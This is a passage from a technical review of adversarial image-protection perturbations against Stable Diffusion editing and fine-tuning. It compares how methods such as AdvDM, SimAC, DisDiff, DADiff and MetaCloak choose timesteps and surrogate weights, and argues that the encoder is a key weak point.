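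However, the restricted attack may find a better perturbation because its gradients are more consistent from one iteration to the next, so the test does not show that smoother surrogates are the cause. Extra iterations only partly make up for inconsistent gradients, because PGD clips the perturbation at the edge of the budget, which gradually erases the effect of earlier steps.

A simple model gives a rough size for this effect. Suppose each step moves a colour value in the right direction with probability p, independently of the other steps, and the budget is 8 steps either way. After many iterations, the value lies on average 4.1 steps in the right direction if p = 0.55, and 6.8 steps if p = 0.65. An attack with noisy gradients can therefore stop improving at about half the budget, however long it runs.

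### Attacking a single timestep

Chen and colleagues considered a related explanation, that large timesteps might work better because their gradients agree more. Ordinary AdvDM is an ensemble attack because it attacks many surrogates in turn, and earlier work on classifiers found that ensembles produce weaker perturbations when their members' gradients disagree.

Chen and colleagues examined this using their matrix of gradient similarities between timesteps of version 1.4. The surrogates in AdvDM 800–900 do have gradients more similar to one another than those in an equally wide range at small t.

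The ablation removes this difference by shrinking each range to one timestep. A perturbation made only at t = 500 reached an FID of 169.1 against version 1.4, and one made only at t = 1,000 reached 195.6. Against version 1.5, the FID was 165.6 at t = 100, 168.6 at t = 500 and 193.1 at t = 1,000, compared with 166.5 without an attack.

The preference for large t therefore does not depend on mixing timesteps, and variety among timesteps seems to matter little for image editing. On version 1.4, a single timestep at the top of the range gives about four-fifths of the improvement over clean images that AdvDM 800–900 achieves.

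But fixing the timestep does not make the gradients equally consistent for every choice of timestep. The attack still draws a new noise sample at every iteration, and the gradient changes with it. The diagonal of the similarity matrix measures how well gradients at one timestep agree across noise samples. The model computes almost the same function at neighbouring timesteps, so if gradients from neighbouring timesteps agree more as t grows, gradients at a single timestep should too. AdvDM 999–1000 therefore probably still has more consistent gradients than AdvDM 99–100.

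A stricter test would average the gradient over many noise samples before each step, at both small and large t. If attacks using small timesteps then worked as well as those using large ones, gradient consistency would explain the result. Otherwise, the case for smoothness would be stronger.

### From the ablations to smoothness

Chen and colleagues conclude from the single-timestep test that similarity among surrogates is not the main cause of the improvement. But the matrix leaves out the editing pipeline, whose gradients are the ones that matter in their theorem.

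So the gradients at t = 850 could be closer in direction to the pipeline's gradient than those at t = 150 are. Attacks at large t would then transfer better even if all timesteps were equally smooth. This is a serious possibility because gradient similarity usually predicted transfer better than smoothness did in the classifier experiments. Chen and colleagues could run a chain attack through up to five denoising steps, so they could have compared each timestep's gradient with that of at least a shortened pipeline.

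Smoothness also never varies on its own in these experiments. Moving from t = 100 to t = 1,000 changes the gradient norm, but also the noise level, the consistency of the gradients and the kind of image detail the network works on. Separating these effects would require surrogates that differ in smoothness at the same timestep. A researcher could make these by fine-tuning the denoising network with a penalty on its input gradients, as Zhang and colleagues did with classifiers.

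The closest result to this comparison is for Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose gradient norms are high at every timestep. Restricting the timesteps did not help on this surrogate. With 2.1 as both surrogate and target, the FID was 205.7 for ordinary AdvDM and 202.1 for AdvDM 800–900. In inpainting, the restricted attack was slightly worse on both targets, and smaller timesteps did better among the plotted ranges.

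Chen and colleagues suggest that other factors decide the ranking when smoothness differs little between timesteps. This is consistent with their theory but makes the theory harder to refute, because the gradient norm on 2.1 is still lowest at large t. They don't say how large the difference must be before smoothness should decide the ranking.

Another possible explanation is that the 2.1 checkpoint they used predicts something other than noise. Stability AI trained it to predict the "velocity", defined as

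v = √ᾱ_t · n − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · E(x)

At small t this is close to the noise n, but at large t it is close to the negative of the clean latent. An attack that treated the output as a noise prediction would therefore optimise nearly the right loss at small t and the wrong one at large t. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they converted the output to a noise prediction. If they did not, the wrong loss alone could explain why large timesteps gave no advantage on 2.1.

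### Timesteps that the editor may never run

Perhaps the most natural reason to prefer some timesteps is that the editing pipeline uses them. An attack would then work best on the denoising steps that the editor runs. These steps depend on the edit strength, which determines where denoising begins.

*Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression* (Son, Lee and Woo, 2024) describes how the strength setting usually determines the amount of noise added in Stable Diffusion's inpainting model. With timesteps rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a strength of 1 adds noise up to timestep 1, and a strength of 0.8 adds noise up to 0.8. Chen and colleagues ran their edits with the diffusers software library. If its image-variation pipeline follows the same rule, a strength of 0.7 starts denoising near t = 700, so the pipeline never runs timesteps 801 to 900.

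In that case, the improvement cannot come from attacking steps the target uses. Under the same assumption, the range from 601 to 700 should have been the best of the high-noise ranges, since it covers the steps the pipeline runs first. However, timesteps above 800 gave better results.

InstructPix2Pix starts from pure noise, so it runs the full range of timesteps, including 801 to 900. Yet the restriction helped less on it than on any other target. A direct match between the timesteps attacked and the timesteps run therefore does not explain this result or the previous one. However, InstructPix2Pix also has different weights, and ordinary AdvDM left less room for improvement.

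How each pipeline takes in the photograph may explain more. When image variation starts at t = 700, the image factor √ᾱ_t is about 0.29 and the noise factor about 0.96, so a perturbation must survive a lot of noise to affect the edit. InstructPix2Pix also gives the network the encoded photograph, without noise, as a separate input at every step. The inpainting models do the same with the part of the photograph they must keep.

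An attack at large t optimises the perturbation under heavy noise, so it may favour changes that survive the noise the editor adds. Nothing in an attack at small t favours such changes. This would explain why perturbations made at t = 100 had no measurable effect on image variation with versions 1.5 and 2.1, but raised InstructPix2Pix's FID from 130.4 to 168.4. It would also explain why restricting the timesteps helped less with inpainting and InstructPix2Pix than with ordinary image variation.

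Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation, but changing the edit strength would be a simple way to do so. At a strength of 0.3, the editor adds little noise, so smaller timesteps should work almost as well as large ones if the advantage of large timesteps comes from surviving noise. If the advantage comes from smoothness, it should remain, because the surrogates stay the same.

The number of denoising steps could also affect the result. *DIA* (2025) tested attacks on editing methods that first trace an image back to its noise, using 20, 50 and 1,000 sampling steps. The attacks generally became weaker with more steps, although its own two methods remained effective at 1,000. *DIA* attributes the weakening to each perturbed step mattering less, which leaves more room for later steps to repair the damage. Chen and colleagues used 100 steps throughout.

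### Other reasons to attack high-noise timesteps

Several other methods concentrate on large t, where denoising begins, for reasons other than smoothness. Son and colleagues do so because these early steps determine an image's layout and overall meaning. Their method, DDD, protects photographs from inpainting by changing the denoising network's internal activations instead of its noise-prediction loss. It estimates the average activation that the photograph normally produces, then perturbs the photograph to push its activations as far from that average as possible.

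DDD draws its timesteps from a narrow distribution around t = 720. Son and colleagues note that timesteps near 1,000 might work best against an editor who uses full strength. They also wanted to protect against a strength of 0.8, so they chose a value below 800, which an edit at that strength would still include. They also found that the network's activations are similar across the early timesteps, so damage at one should carry over to its neighbours.

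In tests by Son and colleagues, the FID between protected and unprotected edits was 119.0 for DDD and 66.3 for PhotoGuard. Both methods used version 1.5 of the inpainting model as surrogate and target. But DDD differs from PhotoGuard in its loss and optimisation as well as its timesteps, so the comparison does not show that t = 720 is a good choice. They also report that moving the centre by 10 makes little difference, but that shift is too small to test the layout explanation against any other.

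The layout explanation also fits Chen and colleagues' images poorly. On version 1.4, the restricted attack mostly produced an unnatural texture and left the content close to the prompt. JPEG compression at quality 85, which mainly removes fine detail, eliminated about two-thirds of the attack's effect. This is only indirect evidence, since a fine pixel pattern can still cause a coarse change in the latent.

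*DiffusionGuard* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) goes further and attacks only the first denoising step. The reason is almost the opposite of the layout argument. Ordinary diffusion models produce coarse shapes first and details later, but inpainting models can draw fine details such as facial features in the first step. Choi and colleagues think this happens because the models receive the visible part of the photograph as an extra input and learn to copy it.

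DiffusionGuard therefore starts from random noise x_T and solves

maximise ‖n_θ(x_T, T, M, x + δ)‖² subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε

where M is the mask and x + δ enters through the extra input. The aim is a very large noise prediction, not an inaccurate one. The method also varies the shape of the mask during the attack, because the protector does not know which mask the editor will draw.

DiffusionGuard works well on SD-Inpainting. Choi and colleagues measured how closely the change in the image followed the change requested in the prompt, using 42 images with ten prompts each. With the mask used to make the perturbation, the score was 24.4 for unprotected images, 21.2 with PhotoGuard and 19.0 with DiffusionGuard. With four new masks per image, it was 24.3 for unprotected images, 24.3 with ordinary AdvDM, 23.3 with PhotoGuard and 21.8 with DiffusionGuard.

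In a separate comparison that kept the mask fixed and changed only the loss, DiffusionGuard's loss again did better than those of AdvDM and PhotoGuard on most measures. However, AdvDM's loss differs from DiffusionGuard's in two ways. It measures prediction error instead of the size of the prediction, and it uses random timesteps instead of the first one. This comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences, but a control that applied DiffusionGuard's loss at random timesteps could.

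Chen and colleagues' argument for large timesteps does not apply to DiffusionGuard, because there the photograph bypasses the noising formula and its influence does not have to fade at t = T. Both methods favour large t, but they attack the network through different inputs.

A newer editing model gives another reason for attacking large timesteps. *DeContext as Defense* (Shen, Cui and Yang, 2025) studies FLUX.1 Kontext, which uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. This model generates the edit from noise and uses information from the original photograph through its attention layers, which let one set of inputs draw on another. DeContext perturbs the photograph so that the model attends less to it while generating the edit.

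Shen and colleagues measured the average size of the loss gradient at each timestep for two inputs, the original photograph and the emerging edit. Gradients for the photograph were larger at large t, while those for the edit were larger at small t. They took this to mean that the photograph mainly guides the early steps, so they sampled t only between 980 and 1,000. The perturbations reduced face-recognition accuracy on the edits by more than 70%.

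Chen and colleagues chose large timesteps because gradients are small there, whereas Shen and colleagues chose them because gradients are large. The findings are compatible because Kontext receives the photograph without added noise, while Stable Diffusion's image-variation pipeline receives it with noise added. They show that gradient size alone is an unreliable guide, because a small gradient can mean either that the surrogate is smooth or that it hardly uses the image.

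DeContext optimises attention instead of prediction error, so it does not replicate the timestep experiment on a newer model. Shen and colleagues also tried the closest equivalent of AdvDM, an attack on Kontext's training loss, but the edits showed only slight blur and changes in lighting, and the person remained recognisable. This casts doubt on whether the basic attack works on such models at all, even before the timesteps are restricted.

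Not every attack on editing depends strongly on the timestep. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) compared three sets of five timesteps, numbered 2 to 10, 5 to 25 and 30 to 50, and found similar performance with each. If these numbers refer to a 50-step schedule, the sets cover most of the noise range, and the result is a clear exception to the preference for large t. If they are ordinary timesteps out of 1,000, all three sets involve very little noise, and the test does not cover large t.

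### Purification and the role of the encoder

An editor can also try to remove a perturbation before using the image. Diffusion-based purification adds noise to the image up to a fixed timestep, t_p, and then denoises it back to timestep 0. This is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried to make perturbations that disrupt this process.

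They argue that raising the noise-prediction loss at timesteps above t_p is "not directly meaningful", because purification never runs those steps. The steps that determine an image's structure are mostly at larger t, so the protector can attack only fine detail. The following table compares this advice with the choices in the other studies.

| Study | Process attacked | Timesteps the process runs | Timesteps attacked |
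|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Image variation, strength 0.7 | About 700 to 0, under the usual rule | 801–900 |
| Chen and colleagues | InstructPix2Pix | Full range | 801–900 |
| Son and colleagues | Inpainting, strength 0.8 to 1 | From between 800 and 1,000 down to 0 | Around 720 |
| Choi and colleagues | Inpainting | Full range | First step only |
| Shen and colleagues | Editing with FLUX.1 Kontext | Full range | 980–1,000 |
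| Yang and colleagues | Purification | t_p to 0 | None above t_p, by their argument |

The first and last rows are hard to reconcile if only the timesteps matter. Image variation at a strength of 0.7 is almost the same procedure as purification with t_p = 700, apart from the prompt. Yang and colleagues' argument implies that timesteps above 700 should be useless against image variation at this strength, but Chen and colleagues' best perturbations came from those timesteps.

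The encoder could account for the difference. The purification model in Yang and colleagues' study works directly on pixels, without an encoder. With Stable Diffusion, a perturbation can corrupt the latent before the first denoising step, so the protection can work even if the editor never runs the timestep that the attack used.

This also fits the earlier argument that, at very large t, raising the noise-prediction loss mostly pushes E(x) away from an average latent for the prompt. AdvDM at large t would therefore behave much like an untargeted encoder attack, with the diffusion model determining the direction in which E(x) moves.

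Yang and colleagues provide some evidence that the encoder matters. When they perturbed the latents directly instead of the pixels, and then trained DreamBooth on those latents, the attack lost most of its effect. However, that experiment tested fine-tuning rather than editing, and Chen and colleagues do not report how far their perturbations moved the latents. Measuring this distance for each of the ten ranges would show whether the ranges that disrupt editing most also change the latent most.

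## Why the preferred timesteps reverse when the target is fine-tuning

Large timesteps gave the strongest perturbations against image editing on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, but Chen and colleagues found that small timesteps worked better against textual inversion. Several methods built for fine-tuning targets also concentrate on small t, but because the loss gradients are large there. Under Chen and colleagues' proxy for smoothness, large gradients indicate the least smooth surrogates.

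### The textual inversion experiment

Chen and colleagues ran textual inversion on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with pictures of cats and aeroplanes from LSUN, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of the aeroplane pictures show only debris or text, so they used CLIP similarity to select the 200 pictures that best matched the category name. They cropped these to 256 × 256 pixels and split them into 40 groups of five. They learned one word from each group and generated 50 images with each word, so every FID value was calculated from 2,000 images.

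The perturbation raised the FID less as the attack used higher ranges of timesteps. Chen and colleagues show this clear trend only in a chart, without exact values.

This is the most direct evidence on timesteps for fine-tuning, because the attacks differ only in the range of t. It covers one fine-tuning technique on one model. The images were also half as wide as those in the editing experiments, so the two sets of tests differed in image size as well as target.

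### Perturbed images as training data

The lower bound on transferability compares a target model's loss on a clean image with its loss on the perturbed image. Chen and colleagues argue that this comparison does not describe fine-tuning, where the perturbed images act as poisoned training data and change the target itself.

One could apply the theorem to a whole training run by fixing the random seeds and treating the run as a single function of the images. But a small change to the images can compound over thousands of training steps, so this function may be far from smooth, and its gradient may have little in common with the gradient of a single noise prediction. The bound would then guarantee nothing, so the practical conclusion is the same.

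The way training uses the images suggests why small t might matter more. Park, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, write the gradient that drives fine-tuning as

∇_θ L = 2 · J_θᵀ · (n_θ(x_t, t) − n)

where J_θ is the matrix of derivatives of the noise prediction with respect to the weights. In textual inversion, the new word's vector takes the place of the weights. For a given t and n, the perturbation can influence this gradient only through the noisy latent x_t.

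Relative to the noise, the same change to the encoded image is about 25 times larger in x_t at t = 100 than at t = 900. The imitator normally draws timesteps uniformly, so about half of the training steps use t = 500 or less, where the perturbation is easier to detect. In the image-variation tests, by contrast, the pipeline added heavy noise before denoising, which obscured the perturbation.

This would explain the reversal without invoking smoothness, but nobody has tested it directly. A researcher could run textual inversion with training restricted to large timesteps. If the explanation is right, perturbations made at large t should regain some of their advantage.

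### Fine detail at small timesteps, layout at large ones

Chen and colleagues suggest a different explanation, based on spatial frequency, which they take from *SimAC* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2023). High frequencies carry fine detail such as skin texture, and low frequencies carry broad shapes and layout. Natural images vary mostly at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so as t grows the noise obscures the fine detail first.

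Wang and colleagues examined this by estimating the clean image from noisy latents at different timesteps and comparing each estimate with the original, frequency by frequency. The errors were mainly in the high frequencies for t between 0 and 100, and in the low frequencies for t between 700 and 800. They also visualised the activations of one layer of the denoising network and found that these responded less to fine detail as t increased.

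They argue from this that attacks at large t are ineffective. In their view, an adversarial perturbation is mostly fine detail, so it can hardly change the broad structure that the network works on at those timesteps.

The measurements support the claim that the network works on different frequencies at different timesteps. A fine pixel pattern may still affect the network at large t, because the encoder can turn it into a coarse change in the latent. The editing results also count against the claim that fine patterns have no effect at large t, since the perturbations made above t = 800 covered the edited images with a fine lattice.

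Chen and colleagues also use the frequency effect to explain why large timesteps did worse in inpainting when the perturbations came from Stable Diffusion 2.1. Smoothness varies little between timesteps in that model.

SimAC is another partial test because it adds a second loss that pushes the activations of chosen layers away from their values on the clean image. Wang and colleagues expected the last layers of the network's decoder to work best, since these respond most to fine detail. With the prompt "a photo of sks person looking at the mirror", where "sks" is the placeholder name that the model learns for the person, a face detector found no face in 91.9% of images when the attack used the last three layers and in 88.2% when it used the first three. With the prompt used for training, the rates were 87.1% and 86.5%, respectively. Both differences are in the predicted direction but too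 small to support the explanation much.

A stronger test would filter the perturbation during the attack to keep only low or only high frequencies. If the frequency explanation is right, the low-frequency version should work best at larger timesteps than the high-frequency version does.

### SimAC's search for large gradients

Anti-DreamBooth samples timesteps uniformly. Wang and colleagues observed that at large t, many entries of its gradient were smaller than 10⁻¹⁰ in absolute value. They concluded that the attack wastes many of its steps, and designed SimAC to find better timesteps for each image before the main attack begins.

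1. Start with the full range of timesteps.
2. Draw five timesteps at random from those that remain, and compute the loss gradient at each.
3. Add up the absolute values of each gradient's entries.
4. Delete the timesteps within 20 of the one with the smallest sum.
5. Take one PGD step on the image, using the gradient with the largest sum.
6. Repeat until at most 100 timesteps remain, or for 50 rounds by default.

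The main attack then samples only from the remaining timesteps. Each round deletes at most about 40 timesteps, so the search needs at least 23 rounds to get from 1,000 to 100. Fifty rounds require 250 gradient computations, compared with 450 PGD steps in the main attack under Wang and colleagues' settings.

PGD complicates the argument about wasted steps, because a tiny gradient moves the image as far as a large one. Only a gradient of exactly zero has no effect, and some of these zeros may be rounding errors, since the common 16-bit number format rounds anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. Multiplying the loss by a large constant before computing the gradient would prevent these errors without changing the timesteps.

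Wang and colleagues also prove that their search raises the expected gradient size, assuming that some timesteps have zero gradient. The theorem does not link gradient size to the damage that remains after fine-tuning.

SimAC's experiments don't isolate the effect of the timestep search. The closest evidence is the average absolute gradient, which rose from 3.36 × 10⁻⁶ with Anti-DreamBooth to 1.23 × 10⁻⁵ with SimAC. This comparison uses the complete SimAC method, so its extra loss on the activations may account for part of the increase.

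In the SimAC paper's tests, which used DreamBooth on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a perturbation budget of 16/255, the complete method improved protection. With the mirror prompt, adding SimAC to Anti-DreamBooth raised the share of images without a detectable face from 42.9% to 91.9%. The identity score, which measures how closely the detected faces resemble the real person, fell from 0.22 to 0.12. With the training prompt, the share without a face rose from 77.3% to 87.1%, but the identity score also rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. SimAC needed only 20 rounds of surrogate training and attack to match Anti-DreamBooth's results after 50.

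### Smaller steps at large timesteps

Liu, An and colleagues (2024), in *Disrupting Diffusion*, keep every timestep but change how far the image moves at each. Their method, DisDiff, is based on a score that combines two properties of the gradient:

score(t) = norm(N_t) − norm(H_t)

N_t is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. H_t is the gradient's entropy, which is low when a few positions account for most of the gradient and high when it is spread evenly. norm rescales each quantity across the timesteps to between 0 and 1. A high score therefore means a large gradient concentrated in a small part of the image.

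The score fell as t increased. Liu and colleagues also found that the network linked the person's placeholder name to irrelevant parts of the picture at large t, and increasingly to the face at small t.

The attack itself does not compute the score. Liu and colleagues use it to justify a fixed schedule that multiplies the PGD step size by

h(t) = ½ · (cos(πt/T) + 1)

This factor is 0.98 at t = 100, 0.50 at t = 500 and 0.02 at t = 900. A step at t = 900 therefore moves the image a fortieth as far as a step at t = 100, so large timesteps contribute almost nothing.

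Liu and colleagues tested the cosine schedule on its own by adding it to Anti-DreamBooth. This left fewer detectable faces and lowered the identity score, but they show these gains only in a chart. The cosine schedule also gave a lower identity score than a logarithmic schedule or one proportional to ᾱ_t. All three schedules shrink the steps as t grows, so the comparison doesn't test whether it is right to favour small timesteps. The cosine schedule also halves the average step size, and a control with uniformly halved steps would show whether that matters.

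### One gradient from every part of the range

*Make the Most of Everything* (Tang, Ye et al., 2025) argues that gradients at all timesteps contain useful information, even if some matter more than others. Its method, DADiff, divides the 1,000 timesteps into 25 equal segments. At each PGD step, it draws one timestep from each segment, adds the 25 gradients, and takes the sign of the total.

This rule produced by far the largest measured gain. With DADiff's other components in place, 32% of images had no detectable face when each step used one random timestep, compared with 93% when each step used all 25. The identity score fell from 0.19 to 0.06, and the FID rose from 372.7 to 464.6.

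However, the 25-timestep version also computes 25 times as many gradients of the noise-prediction loss, or 7,500 instead of 300 over 300 PGD steps. Averaging 25 gradients reduces noise, which would help even if all the timesteps came from the same narrow range. Tang and colleagues found that the loss rose steadily with the combined gradient and fluctuated with a single one, which fits this simpler explanation. Drawing 25 timesteps from only the lowest or highest tenth of the range would separate the effect of coverage from that of averaging.

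The gain may also depend on DADiff's other losses, which disrupt the network's attention layers. In a separate test, Tang and colleagues kept only the noise-prediction loss and appear to have still combined 25 gradients. If so, the result can be compared with Anti-DreamBooth, which uses the same loss with one timestep per step. DADiff left 59% of images without a face, compared with 37% for Anti-DreamBooth, a much smaller gain than the one from 32% to 93%.

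DADiff covers the timestep range evenly, but it adds the raw gradients before taking the sign, so timesteps with large gradients dominate the total. Tang and colleagues report that gradient size falls as t grows, so small timesteps have the most influence here too.

### Large gradients and smooth surrogates

SimAC and DisDiff thus favour the timesteps that Chen and colleagues' proxy ranks as least smooth, and DADiff's sum gives them the most weight. If smoothness decided the outcome for every target, all three methods would concentrate on the worst surrogates.

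The sum of absolute gradient values has a specific meaning under a budget that limits each colour value. If the loss is nearly linear over the budget ε, the most that any perturbation can raise it is

ε · Σ |∂L/∂x_i|

where the sum runs over all colour values. SimAC therefore keeps the timesteps at which a perturbation can raise the loss most, to a first approximation.

This matters for fine-tuning because the imitator trains on the same loss, averaged over all timesteps. The gradient of that average is the average of the gradients at each timestep, and the gradients at small t dominate it. AdvDM loses this weighting because it takes the sign of the gradient at one timestep at a time. SimAC and DisDiff partly restore it, and DADiff does so by adding the gradients across timesteps before taking the sign.

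An editing pipeline never computes the noise-prediction loss against known noise, so there is no comparable reason to favour large gradients when attacking one. The preferences for large and small t can therefore both be right for their own targets. Neither preference is direct evidence about smoothness, because gradient size is only a proxy for it.

Tests on several model versions complicate the case for small t. Tang and colleagues compared the methods on DreamBooth, with 32 people and five prompts. The table gives the share of generated images without a detectable face when the surrogate and the target started from the same version of Stable Diffusion.

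| Method | Version 1.4 | Version 1.5 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 9% | 7% | 6% |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 48% | 37% | 16% |
| SimAC | 29% | 26% | 70% |
| DisDiff | 19% | 62% | 70% |
| DADiff | 94% | 93% | 72% |

SimAC beat Anti-DreamBooth only on version 2.1, which Wang and colleagues mainly used. It did worse on 1.4 and 1.5, even though small timesteps worked better against textual inversion on 1.5. DisDiff's results on version 1.4 also conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, who measured 96% for DisDiff and 88% for Anti-DreamBooth with their own settings.

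SimAC and DisDiff each include an extra loss, so the table can't show that their timestep rules caused the failures. It still weakens any general claim that small timesteps are best for fine-tuning. The best timesteps may depend on the model version and the fine-tuning technique, as well as on whether the target is fine-tuned at all.

### Surrogate weights for a target that keeps changing

A protector facing DreamBooth also has to choose the surrogate's weights, because the imitator will change the target's. Ideally, the protector would solve

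maximise D(θ*(δ)) subject to ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε, where θ*(δ) minimises L(x + δ; θ)

Here D measures how badly the fine-tuned model reproduces the person, and θ*(δ) is the imitator's final weights. Every change to the perturbation changes these weights, so an exact solution would require a new training run for each candidate. Existing methods approximate θ*(δ) in different ways.

AdvDM uses the pretrained weights throughout the attack and does not account for fine-tuning. One of Anti-DreamBooth's two versions, fully-trained surrogate model guidance (FSMG), fine-tunes a surrogate on clean photographs of the person and then keeps it fixed during the attack. That surrogate has learned the person's face but, unlike the imitator's model, is never trained on perturbed images.

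In each round of alternating surrogate and perturbation learning (ASPL), the protector trains the surrogate briefly on clean photographs, attacks it with several PGD steps, and then trains it on the perturbed photographs. Wang and colleagues used 50 rounds, each with 3 surrogate-training steps and 9 PGD steps. The perturbation therefore has to work against a surrogate that has already begun to adapt to it.

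The imitator's model changes during training, so MetaCloak optimises the perturbation against a pool of surrogates at different stages of fine-tuning. It also applies random image transformations so that the protection survives changes such as compression.

Ye and colleagues compared all of these on DreamBooth models of 50 people and 50 artists.

| Method | Surrogate weights | FID, faces | FID, artworks |
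|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 199.9 | 320.6 |
| FSMG | Fine-tuned on clean images, then fixed | 328.9 | 379.0 |
| AdvDM | Pretrained, fixed | 344.2 | 379.5 |
| ASPL | Updated during the attack | 356.4 | 393.3 |
| SimAC | Updated during the attack | 362.5 | 409.9 |
| MetaCloak | Pool of training stages | 381.3 | 395.5 |

Fine-tuning the surrogate once on clean images, as FSMG does, gave no improvement over AdvDM. Updating it during the attack, as ASPL does, gave an improvement of only 12 to 14 points. MetaCloak led on faces and SimAC on artworks. Ye and colleagues found SimAC strongest at a perturbation budget of 4/255 and MetaCloak strongest on most quality measures at 16/255.

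FSMG may be weaker partly because it uses less of its perturbation budget. At 16/255, its perturbed faces had a PSNR of 29.0, compared with 27.1 for ASPL. ASPL's perturbations thus had roughly 50% more mean squared error, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of weights.

### When the imitator trains differently

Imitating fine-tuning in the surrogate also requires assuming a training prompt and technique. Wang and colleagues made perturbations with the placeholder name "sks" and then ran DreamBooth with "t@t" instead. With the mirror prompt, the share of images without a detectable face dropped from 91.9% to 30.5%.

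Results for other fine-tuning techniques vary widely. When Liu and colleagues tested Anti-DreamBooth against LoRA, 68% of images had no detectable face. Tang and colleagues found 0%, and Wang and colleagues found 45% with the training prompt and 17% with a portrait prompt. The three studies used different settings, which evidently matter as much as the choice of protection method.

Park and colleagues ran a newer comparison using LoRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with 20 people and a budget of 12/255. They multiplied the identity score by the share of images with a detectable face, so a lower result means better protection. Without protection the result was 0.443. AdvDM reduced it to 0.345, MetaCloak to 0.331 and Anti-DreamBooth to 0.311.

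The more elaborate surrogates therefore added little here and took far longer. Protecting one image took 11 seconds with AdvDM, 92 seconds with Anti-DreamBooth and almost 28 minutes with MetaCloak. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to MetaCloak because the imitator trained on the protected images without first compressing or transforming them. Park and colleagues also tested their own method, which scored 0.061.

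Park and colleagues suggest a reason why raising the training loss may be a poor strategy. According to earlier work they cite, a model fine-tuned on perturbed images learns to correct the errors those images share, and applies that correction when it generates new ones. An attack like AdvDM pushes each image's prediction error in a different direction, so the model has no consistent error to learn. Their method instead pushes the errors of all the images in the same direction.

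If this account is correct, choosing timesteps by how much they can raise the loss addresses only part of the problem. PhotoGuard's encoder attack, which moves every image towards one target latent and uses no timesteps, reached 0.151 in the same comparison and took about 4 seconds per image.

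## Choosing the surrogate's weights, component and architecture

In the image-variation tests by Chen and colleagues, a protector who knew that an editor used Stable Diffusion 2.1 would have done better to make the perturbation on version 1.4. AdvDM 800–900 raised the FID of version 2.1's edits from 195.8 to 202.1 when made on version 2.1. When made on version 1.4, it raised the FID to 251.6, an increase about nine times as large.

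### When the matching version is the worse surrogate

For each surrogate, the table gives the FID of edits made by version 2.1. The encoder attack is again Mist with w = 0.

| Attack | Made on 1.4 | Made on 1.5 | Made on 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 213.7 | 217.3 | 205.7 |
| AdvDM 800–900 | 251.6 | 249.7 | 202.1 |
| Chain attack | 228.9 | 211.1 | 209.3 |
| Encoder attack | 233.4 | 231.2 | 231.3 |

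The result was similar for SD-2-Inpainting, which belongs to the version 2 family. Its FID was 105.8 on clean images. AdvDM 800–900 raised this to 168.9 with version 1.4 as the surrogate, but only to 123.3 with version 2.1. The same attack made on version 2.1 barely affected version 1.4, whose FID was 167.2, against 164.3 on clean images. Version 2.1 was the worse surrogate for this attack on all six targets, so the problem seems to lie with the surrogate rather than with any particular pairing of surrogate and target.

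Chen and colleagues attribute this to smoothness, since version 2.1 has larger gradient norms at every timestep. They conclude that a smoother surrogate can be better than one with the target's own weights. Their theorem doesn't fully cover this comparison because it uses one β for both the surrogate and the target. If the target is sharp, β must be large whichever surrogate the protector picks. The proof also works with a separate β for each model, as in the bound by Zhang and colleagues, and that version supports choosing the smoother surrogate.

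The two rival explanations for version 2.1's weakness, its larger intended image size and its velocity predictions, also apply here. If the attack code treated velocity as noise, the computed error at large t would consist mostly of the freshly drawn noise. Successive gradients would point in unrelated directions and largely cancel. The same mistake would distort the gradient norms that make version 2.1 look sharp.

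Stability AI also released a version of 2.1 that works at 512 × 512 pixels and predicts noise. Repeating the experiment with that checkpoint would remove both problems. If the checkpoint were still a poor surrogate, smoothness would be a more convincing explanation.

The chain attack is relevant here because it differentiates through real denoising steps and doesn't use the noise-prediction loss, but its scores are probably too erratic to settle the question. It also did worse with version 2.1 as the surrogate than with 1.4, but it did almost as badly with version 1.5, a close relative of 1.4.

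### An encoder that hardly changes between versions

Unlike the other attacks in the table, the encoder attack works equally well from every version. Against version 1.4, it reached an FID of 181.7 with 1.4 as the surrogate and 182.1 with 2.1. Across all six editing targets, the scores from these two surrogates differ by 0.2 to 2.7 points, about as much as the scores from 1.4 and 1.5, which share an encoder.

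The attack therefore can't distinguish version 2.1's encoder from version 1.4's. *A Grey-box Attack against Latent Diffusion Model-based Image Editing by Posterior Collapse* (Guo, Lei and colleagues, 2024) describes the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.0 as essentially a fine-tuned copy of version 1.5's.

A protector who computes a perturbation on version 1.4, when the editor uses version 2.1, has the wrong denoising network but nearly the right encoder. Every perturbation in the table passes through that encoder, so the attack is close to white-box in that respect. Good transfer from 1.4 to 2.1 is therefore weak evidence about transfer to a model with a different encoder.

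The two surrogates' encoders behave alike, so the gap of almost 50 points between the surrogates for AdvDM 800–900 must come from the gradients that their denoising networks pass back to the encoders.

### Evidence that the encoder is the weak point

Xue, Liang and colleagues use several observations in *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation* to argue that the encoder accounts for most of the damage even when the protector attacks the noise-prediction loss.

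One comparison of AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist measured how much each changes an image and its latent, using a common scale. The largest change in the latent could be ten times the largest change in the pixels. This is possible because the encoder turns 786,432 colour values into 16,384 latent values, so each latent value depends on many pixels. If a perturbation moves all those pixels in the direction that raises the latent value, many tiny changes add up. Random noise of the same size would have been a useful control, because its effects would mostly cancel out.

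They also decoded the perturbed latents without denoising them first. The decoded images already showed the defects that appeared in the edits, such as colourful distortions with AdvDM or the target pattern with Mist. The denoising network therefore seems to pass on damage already present in the latent.

Xue and colleagues bypassed the encoder by running PGD directly on the latent. The network's noise predictions remained reasonable even with a budget nearly ten times the usual pixel budget, measured on a common scale. An attack on a pixel-space diffusion model, with a budget of 16/255 and 100 steps, also failed.

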